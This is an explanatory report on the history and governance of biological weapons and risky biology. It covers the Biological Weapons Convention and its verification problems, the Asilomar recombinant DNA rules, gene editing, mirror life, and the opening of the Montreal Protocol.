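Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting people against attack. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. *Biological Weapons*, a page from the United Nations disarmament centre UNRCPD, reproduces the article.

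Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans things by their intended use rather than by name. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the convention's meetings, explains that everything relevant is prohibited unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A vaccine laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax spores, but it would break the ban by keeping a tonne of them, dried and milled to the size that lodges in human lungs.

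Because Article I does not list the agents it bans, new techniques do not create gaps. In 1972 nobody could build a virus from chemicals. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, and in 2017 news came that a Canadian team had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a similar way. Article I covers toxins and germs "whatever their origin or method of production", so a state that synthesises a virus for a weapon breaks the treaty just as if it had taken the virus from a sick animal. Article I also covers viruses designed with artificial intelligence, which the chair of the current negotiations raised in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Nobody has found a way round Article I as simple as the one round the Outer Space Treaty, whose drafters banned nuclear weapons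 "in orbit" and soon faced a missile that stopped short of a full orbit.

One weakness of the convention is that a breach depends on intention, which is hard to see. Article I does not mention research, and it lets states handle dangerous germs to defend against them. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials said both projects were defensive. Some arms control lawyers thought the bomblet was a breach, because the ban on delivery devices has no exception for protective purposes. The text does not settle the question, and the convention has no court or inspectorate to decide it.

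### What parties can do about a suspected breach

A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of spraying crop-eating insects over the island from an aircraft. Diplomats met in Geneva, a dozen or so governments sent technical comments, and the chairman reported that they could not reach a firm conclusion.

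Article VI allows parties to complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Russia was the first to do so, in October 2022, when it alleged that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The allegation was weak, but even a strong one against a permanent member of the Council could be blocked, because permanent members can veto an investigation of themselves. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which led the negotiations for the convention, all held vetoes.

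Article VII, which no state has yet invoked, obliges parties to help a state endangered by a violation. Article X promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. *BWC Article X* (2025) observes that each party decides for itself what the article requires, because no protocol or institution defines it. Many developing countries regard export controls on fermenters and cultures as a breach of Article X. Exporting countries reply that Article III forbids them to help anyone make weapons.

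The convention has no system of verification. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and inspection would have been difficult in any case. Tanks used to grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a state can destroy its stock before a visit and grow another from a small vial in weeks. British and American officials also reasoned that a state that cheated would gain little, because Britain and the United States had nuclear weapons. The American government had said much the same about hidden bombs in orbit, but a large biological programme turned out to be quite easy to hide inside a civilian drugs industry.

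### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Around the time it signed the convention, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that the new techniques of genetic engineering could produce better ones. In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines, and hid much of the expanded programme inside it. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run. Alibek had reasons to impress the Americans, but American specialists who later helped to dismantle Stepnogorsk found buildings on the scale he described.

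On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Soviet officials blamed black-market meat from infected animals. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, and received the same answer. It did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

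The evidence came from people with no role in the treaty. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson brought a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to interview families and work out where each victim had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, a pattern that tainted meat would not have produced. Meselson's team calculated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause the deaths, though other estimates are much higher.

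By then the programme was ending. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments had confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, banned any work that violated the convention, and in May he said publicly that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia also declared to the convention's other parties that an offensive programme had existed from 1946 until March 1992. That September it agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

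Russia took thirteen years to admit that the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk came from a leak at a Soviet military facility. The truth emerged through a defector, two pathologists and a change of government. The convention's provisions for consultation (Article V) and complaints to the Security Council (Article VI) had not revealed it.

### Voluntary reports and a very small office

In 1986, with Sverdlovsk still unexplained, the parties agreed at their second review conference to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters. They call these reports confidence-building measures. In 1991 they added vaccine plants, defence research and past weapons programmes.

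The reports are not legally binding, and *BWC Confidence Building Measures* finds no year before 2021 in which more than half of the parties filed one. The number filing has since risen, to 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about 60 per cent of the parties, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). In a briefing available in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, said that the number of parties that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. His staff had trained officials from 145 parties to file.

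More filing does not necessarily mean more scrutiny. Feakes also described a 2024 workshop poll of about 60 national officials, in which 29 per cent said they never looked at other countries' reports and only 7 per cent said they did so regularly. Governments mark about two-thirds of the reports as restricted, so outside experts cannot read them, and nobody is assigned to check or even summarise them. A state with a secret weapons programme could file its forms on time every April, and Feakes reminded delegates that the forms were never meant for judging whether a state was complying.

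The convention's Implementation Support Unit, set up in 2006, organises meetings, collects the parties' reports and encourages more states to join. It began with three staff, and in 2022 the parties agreed to add a fourth. By comparison, the organisation that verifies the chemical weapons ban employs about 500 people.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The most serious attempt to add verification began in January 1995, when negotiators in Geneva started work on a legally binding protocol. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their defence programmes, highest-security laboratories and main vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly selected declared sites and could have investigated a suspected breach if another party asked and enough members agreed.

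On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. Its ambassador argued that visits to declared sites would expose American defence research and drug companies' commercial secrets without catching a state that hid its weapons work elsewhere. The talks required consensus, so this refusal stopped them. At the review conference that December the United States tried to abolish the negotiating group, and delegates suspended the meeting for a year.

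The United States was right about random visits, which would probably not have uncovered Biopreparat's secret work. Supporters of the protocol had the more modest aim of making states declare their sites. Each state would then have to keep its account consistent, and odd declarations would give others grounds to demand an investigation. Supporters also pointed out that American negotiators had helped to weaken the visits that Washington then called too weak.

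After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations teams searched Iraq for biological weapons, with far wider powers than the protocol would have given inspectors. Iraq denied for four years that it had made any. Then the inspectors worked out from suppliers' records that it had imported almost 40 tonnes of the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, many times what its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The inspectors had in effect applied the test in Article I, by comparing a quantity with its supposed purpose. This showed that the test can work, but the inspectors needed the authority to go almost anywhere in a defeated country, and no state has offered that voluntarily.

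Within months of the American rejection, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefense laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before any trial. The convention binds states, so it restricts individuals only through Article IV, which requires each party to ban the weapons on its own territory.

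### The Working Group since 2022

Verification stayed off the agenda until late 2022, when the ninth review conference set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention. The group's subjects include scientific change, compliance and verification, national laws, and help for poorer countries. The conference gave it fifteen meeting days a year for four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that date.

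In December 2025 the annual meeting of the parties to the convention could not adopt a programme of work, according to the official report from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). According to CBW Events (2025), delegates discussed only procedure because of Russian objections, which none of the dozen or so speakers openly supported.

Drafting has gone better. According to Guthrie, negotiators had provisionally accepted about 60 per cent of the draft report when they met on 9 February 2026 and about 75 per cent by the end of that week. When the August session closed, the support unit put the figure at 93.5 per cent. These percentages somewhat overstate the progress, because they count words and the disputed words matter most. Every agreed paragraph also lapses if the report as a whole fails.

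The draft would create two permanent bodies. One would advise on science and technology, with a large group open to all parties and a committee of up to 25 experts to write its reports. In August, delegates agreed that it would report every year. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats, identifies this body as the area of clearest progress that month. The other would arrange the help and exchange promised in Article X. On verification, delegates have agreed only that next year's review conference should set up another working group to study it.

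In August the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, set aside the hardest questions for separate talks:

- **Consensus.** Some states want every decision of the new bodies to need unanimous agreement, which would give each party a veto over them.
- **Annual meetings.** Delegates disagree on whether the parties may take decisions every year or must wait for the review conference, which comes round about every five years.
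- **Sanctions and export controls.** This is the old quarrel over Article X, and Guthrie considers it probably the most difficult of all.

States also disagree about what any future verification should cover. In February the United States wanted the new group to look only at Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of those wanted checks on whether rich countries were honouring Article X. Another dispute is whether every verification measure must be legally binding.

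Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions and reports that most others support the package, but his daily accounts suggest the obstruction is less one-sided. The United States was the only delegation to object to letting donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer countries, and the only one to hold out against a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the experts.

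The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates by video to agree on the report that week. He told them that the convention had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If they agree, the report goes to the tenth review conference in 2027. If that conference only starts another round of study, the parties may be unable to put anything into effect until the next one, in about 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk privately about moving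 the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no counterpart to the disputed Article X.

### A lasting norm or a cover for cheating

Guthrie argues that the convention's weak institutions obscure its success. Biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century as many people feared they would, and he gives the ban much of the credit. No government today says it has them or claims a right to them, whereas nuclear powers display their missiles openly. The United States currently accuses only Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, though it has doubts about a few other countries.

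Much of that restraint came before the treaty. Britain had dropped its offensive work by the end of the 1950s, and Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969. In those countries, the convention made it harder to restart a weapons program. In 1990, for example, Congress implemented the convention with a law that made it a crime for anyone in the United States to develop a biological weapon. A president who wanted to restart the program would have to get that law changed in public.

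Critics argue that the ban disarmed the states that complied and protected one that cheated. The Soviet case partly supports this. The programme grew after Moscow signed, and because the treaty had no inspectors, Western governments could do little about their suspicions. But the treaty probably did not cause the growth. Soviet scientists had new techniques to try and a leadership willing to pay for them, and Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without the convention, the Soviet Union would probably still have had a large programme, and Nixon's successors, free to reverse his decision, might have restarted the American one.

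The ban also meant that, once the cheating came to light, Yeltsin could not defend the programme as a normal part of national defence, the way he could defend Russia's nuclear missiles. He shut down at least the part that outsiders could see. South Africa, a party since 1975, likewise hid its biological work behind front companies in the 1980s and abandoned it in the 1990s. Secrecy makes a weapon less useful, because an army cannot easily train with a weapon it denies having and cannot use it to deter an enemy that does not know it exists.

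The norm against biological weapons was strong enough to make governments hide them and, in some cases, give them up, but it did not stop a determined state from building them. It has also helped the norm that most generals found these weapons slow and unreliable. A germ that acted faster, or that came with a vaccine for the attacker's own troops, would tempt them more. Article I already bans such a weapon, but the convention gives no inspectors the right to search for one.

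## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. Scientists usually put it into bacteria, which copy it every time they divide and may also use it to make a protein, such as human insulin.

The pause that eleven American scientists requested in July 1974 ended seven months later, at the Asilomar conference. The conference produced no treaty or international organisation. Research agencies wrote the rules that followed. The agencies could change these rules quickly, but had little power over anyone who did not need their money.

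### From one student's experiment to a worldwide request

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use the monkey virus SV40 to carry new genes into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated early polio vaccines, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells, so millions of people had already received it, with no sign of harm. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

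Mertz described the plan in June 1971 during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, called Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, writes that Berg at first saw no real danger, while Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, told him she would not continue. That autumn, after consulting other biologists, Berg postponed the experiment.

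The worry spread beyond one laboratory once joining DNA became easy. In 1972 researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so pieces from any two sources will attach to each other. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote a letter warning that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. *Science* printed it that September.

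The academy asked Berg to form a committee, which met for a single day in April 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, then asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

1. making plasmids that would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or a toxin they did not already have, or that would combine resistances in ways unknown in nature;
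2. joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked colleagues only to think hard before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The rest of genetics carried on.

The pause lasted from 26 July 1974 to 27 February 1975. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists universally observed it. Nobody was checking, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. But the letter did change some scientists' work. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, promised to stop experiments of the first type he had already begun.

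### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists came to Asilomar on 24 February 1975, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists also attended, after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes long technical talks and rising tempers. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without the strict categories the panel proposed.

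On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists what legal liability they might face if someone fell ill, and predicted that government would insist on a say. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a draft statement. The next morning Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed a vote on whether work should go ahead with safeguards, and almost everyone agreed that it should. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the wording.

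### Matching the containment to the risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* rests on one rule, that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. Physical containment means equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside a laboratory. Biological containment means using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside one. The statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk and advised against a few for the time being, such as cloning toxin genes. The levels were meant to be revised as evidence came in.

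The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference. On 23 June 1976 it issued full guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar statement. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes their physical containment levels, which ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory that few institutions had. P3 required safety cabinets and lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air leaked in rather than out.

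Biological containment had three grades. EK1 used K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which seldom settles in a healthy gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid until the recombinant DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people.

Suppose a biologist wanted to find the chicken gene for a protein in egg white. The simplest method was to chop up all the chicken's DNA and put the fragments into bacteria. Some fragments might contain a dormant virus, and the biologist would not know which, so the guidelines required P3 and EK2. If the biologist first purified the desired fragment to 99 per cent and had evidence that it carried no harmful genes, either kind of containment could drop by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the biologist had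 a colony of bacteria carrying the gene and tests had shown the gene to be harmless, P2 and EK1 were enough. The same search in monkey DNA would have started at P4 with EK2, because a monkey virus is more likely than a chicken virus to infect people.

These rules delayed some work well beyond the seven months of the pause. By January 1977 NIH had certified only three EK2 combinations, two of which used a weakened strain that Curtiss had developed, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. A biologist without access to a P4 laboratory still could not clone DNA from most animal viruses.

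The guidelines also prohibited six kinds of work for the time being, including using DNA from the most dangerous germs, cloning the genes for very strong toxins such as botulinum, and releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment.

### How the rules spread without a treaty

In the United States, the guidelines spread through research grants. At first they bound only NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, but other federal agencies then agreed to require them too. The guidelines were never law, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who took federal money. Companies could choose whether to comply.

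Some cities went further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier work in 1976 while a panel of residents studied it, then passed its own ordinance. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that such local rules helped the biotechnology industry grow around Boston.

Britain wrote a separate code. A government working party began studying the question in July 1974, the month of the American letter. In 1976 a second working party recommended a national board, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, to judge experiments case by case. Laboratory employees and members of the public sat on the group alongside scientists. The British code banned no experiment outright, but it was stricter than the NIH guidelines about ordinary laboratories and put more weight on training staff.

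Many smaller European countries did not want to start from nothing and turned to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists partly funded by European governments. Its committee on recombinant DNA, which first met in February 1976, recommended the American guidelines (Cassata and de Chadarevian 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). That autumn a committee of the European Science Foundation, which represents national research councils and academies, recommended the British ones, and EMBO left each country to choose. The World Health Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions also had committees on the subject, but these too could only advise.

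This loose network worked partly because the same few people sat on many of the committees. Brenner, for example, helped to organise Asilomar, joined EMBO's committee and attended the meetings where Americans drafted the NIH guidelines. Scientists in all these countries also wanted similar rules, because a country with tougher ones would fall behind in research.

### Loosening the rules

That rivalry soon loosened the rules. In 1977 experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ, and in November EMBO's committee called for much looser containment. French authorities approved an experiment with DNA from adenovirus, a cause of respiratory infections, in a P3 laboratory, while American rules still required the stricter P4. In December John Tooze of EMBO presented the European case at an NIH hearing, and the *New York Times* reported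 that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not.

In January 1978 American and European virologists met at Ascot in England. They concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and often less risky. NIH adopted most of their advice in revised guidelines that December. The guidelines also moved the burden of proof to whoever wanted special precautions.

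Meanwhile, EMBO was testing whether bacteria and plasmids carrying DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, could infect mouse cells. None of the recombinants was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. But the committee could not cite these results until February 1980, more than a year after NIH had relaxed its rules. The virologists' judgement at Ascot turned out to be right, though competition had hurried the decision. A high-containment laboratory that European governments had paid for in Heidelberg was soon obsolete.

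By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some were part of high school biology. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had by then started reviewing gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients. In 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee. It eventually kept it, but left the power to approve trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

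In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that the committee had reviewed. Officials then found that researchers running similar trials had failed to report hundreds of serious problems to NIH. From 2016 the committee examined only selected trials. In August 2018 NIH proposed to end the reviews, and it did so the following April, saying that they duplicated the work of the FDA and local boards (NIH, 2019). The committee now has a new name and advises on emerging biotechnologies in general. The guidelines still govern laboratory work.

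### How well it worked

A voluntary pause should lead to adequate rules, and this one did in just under two years, from the 1974 letter to the NIH guidelines. It is harder to say whether the rules prevented any harm. No one has linked the technique to a public health danger, which could mean that the precautions were good or that the scientists had overestimated the hazard.

Most of the experiments were probably never seriously dangerous. If the early precautions had been holding back a serious danger, relaxing them should have exposed it. Biologists later carried out millions of experiments with few of the original safeguards, and no such danger appeared. This evidence does not cover the experiments that stayed under tight control, such as cloning the genes for the strongest toxins, which still requires special NIH approval.

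A decision based on an overestimate of the risk can still be reasonable. In 1974 nobody knew how the new bacteria would behave, and a delay of some months did fairly little harm to science. Fredrickson argues that a fair judgement has to ignore both the absence of disasters and the later benefits, since the people at Asilomar could not have foreseen either. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, at the height of the controversy, Berg was asked whether he regretted speaking up. He said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do", but added that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

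Critics object first to the choice of participants. Berg chose the final list of guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking that the pause continue until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Berg and Singer reply that the public debate afterwards produced a consensus for measured rules. Britain is a better guide to what wider participation would have meant. Laboratory workers and members of the public helped run the system there, and research continued under rules that Singer found broadly similar to the American ones.

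The organisers also left out ethics and weapons. Berg and Singer say they deliberately set ethics aside because time was short and changing human genes was still a distant prospect. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, since Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was starting to use the same techniques in its secret weapons programme. But laboratory safety rules could not have stopped that programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), prohibited the programme but did not stop it either.

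The conference also avoided the subject of money. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the method developed by Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause. Some Europeans already suspected the Americans of using the pause to keep rivals out, and the patent is unlikely to have reassured them. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. The rules also came under commercial pressure. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid before NIH had certified it.

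Critics also charge that scientists regulated themselves to keep politicians out. Berg more or less admitted this. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing Asilomar with later debates on gene editing, quotes him saying that researchers feared "crippling restrictions" if the public debated the matter. Members of Congress drafted bills to control the research, but none became law. Although the motive was self-interested, the first rules were strict enough to annoy many of the people who had to follow them. A statute might have lasted longer and covered companies, but it would have been much harder to relax once the fears proved exaggerated.

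### Heritable gene editing

Scientists tried something similar after 2012, when a tool called CRISPR made it cheap to change genes at a chosen spot. A person whose genes were edited as an embryo would pass the change to any children. In 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, urged scientists not to attempt such edits in patients for the time being. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

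In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born in 2019. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

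The 1974 letter made a simpler request than the 2015 statement. It named two types of experiment, which only a few laboratories could then do, and promised a meeting within months to decide what came next. The agencies that paid for most of the work then made the meeting's conclusions a condition of their grants. The 2015 statement set no date, left "broad agreement" undefined and had no comparable enforcement. Fertility clinics are also spread around the world and funded by patients' fees, so a research agency has little influence over them.

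The statement may still have discouraged others, and no further births are publicly known since the third child's. Laws probably explain part of that. Since late 2015, for instance, Congress has barred the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2025, however, an American start-up raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

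### Mirror life

A more recent warning concerns mirror life, which does not exist. Many molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because those systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria.

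Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave up the project. Scientists discussed the danger at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. John Glass, an American synthetic biologist who also signed the warning, says almost everyone now thinks making mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). By June 2026, some scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

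They have found it harder to agree on where the research should stop. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and could make good medicines, since the body breaks them down slowly. The most disputed step is building a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins. It would make such drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium.

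Governments were still at an early stage of dealing with mirror life in late 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published that November by the American research institute RAND, explains the basic science to officials who may be new to the idea and puts the first mirror organism perhaps ten to thirty years away. Existing rules leave gaps. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium that a state made as a weapon, but not one that a laboratory made out of curiosity. Tucholski (2026) argues in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that oversight based on types of organism and DNA sequence is a poor fit for cells built from scratch, and building a cell from scratch is one of the likelier routes to mirror life. Research agencies could partly close these gaps by refusing to fund the last steps toward a mirror organism, just as NIH refused to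 fund the most dangerous cloning experiments in 1976.

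## The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later extensions

The Montreal Protocol limits its parties' production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone, a form of oxygen in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. States adopted it in September 1987, it entered into force in January 1989, and every country now belongs. In November 2026 the head of the treaty's Ozone Secretariat told delegates that the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

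Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were already in everyday use, unlike the experiments that biologists paused in 1974. CFCs cooled refrigerators and cars, drove deodorant out of spray cans, filled the bubbles in insulating foam and cleaned circuit boards.

### From hypothesis to proof, 1974 to 1988

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis about where CFCs end up. Manufacturers liked these gases because they do not burn, poison people or react with many other substances. Because they are so unreactive, nothing near the ground destroys them. They drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a stray oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine free to attack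 more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound.

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and the forecasts kept changing as chemists revised their estimates of reaction speeds. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Even so, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but growing CFC sales for refrigeration, foam and electronics soon offset much of the drop.

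The United Nations Environment Programme opened treaty talks in 1982. The countries that had banned CFC spray cans wanted everyone else to do the same, while the European Community, which had capped its capacity to make CFCs, wanted a worldwide cap. On 22 March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, a framework convention, which sets general aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols. The parties promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, but they did not have to cut CFCs. They also agreed to resume talks on a protocol with binding limits.

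Less than eight weeks later, on 16 May, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had thinned by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, but others suggested the solar cycle or a change in the winds.

The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute when 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The same day, a NASA research aircraft from southern Chile flew into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply wherever there was more chlorine monoxide, the compound formed when chlorine reacts with ozone. NASA announced the first results two weeks later. In March 1988 an international panel of more than a hundred scientists concluded that CFCs were largely responsible for the hole, and that ozone had also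 thinned by up to 3 per cent over much of the northern hemisphere since 1969.

### A treaty based on theory or on a shock

On one reading, governments acted on a theory. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because scientists could not yet explain it. They relied instead on computer models that predicted slow, worldwide ozone loss. The United States also faced pressures unrelated to the hole. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American campaign group, had sued the government in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs further, and the settlement set a 1987 deadline for a decision. American firms facing new rules at home wanted foreign competitors to face them too.

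The other reading is that the ozone hole was decisive. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any limit. Thirty months later they agreed to halve CFC use, although the forecasts available when the talks resumed were no more alarming than those of the late 1970s. Meanwhile, colour images of the hole had appeared on television around the world, and the discovery and its coverage probably had some effect on the ministers who instructed the delegates.

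The size of the cut supports the first reading, at least for 1987. Anyone who believed that CFCs were causing the hole had little reason to settle for a 50 per cent cut, which would have left chlorine levels rising for decades. The hole probably made ministers readier to sign the protocol, but it did not determine its terms. The 1990 decision to end CFC production altogether responded to measured damage. Even then, most of the skin cancers and crop losses that people feared had not happened, so the protocol still counts as anticipatory, at the third step of the timing scale.

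### The first cuts and the rules for changing them

The 1987 text covered five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries had to freeze their production and consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by 50 per cent from July 1998. For halons, they had to make only a freeze, from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals a head could wait ten years before starting the same cuts.

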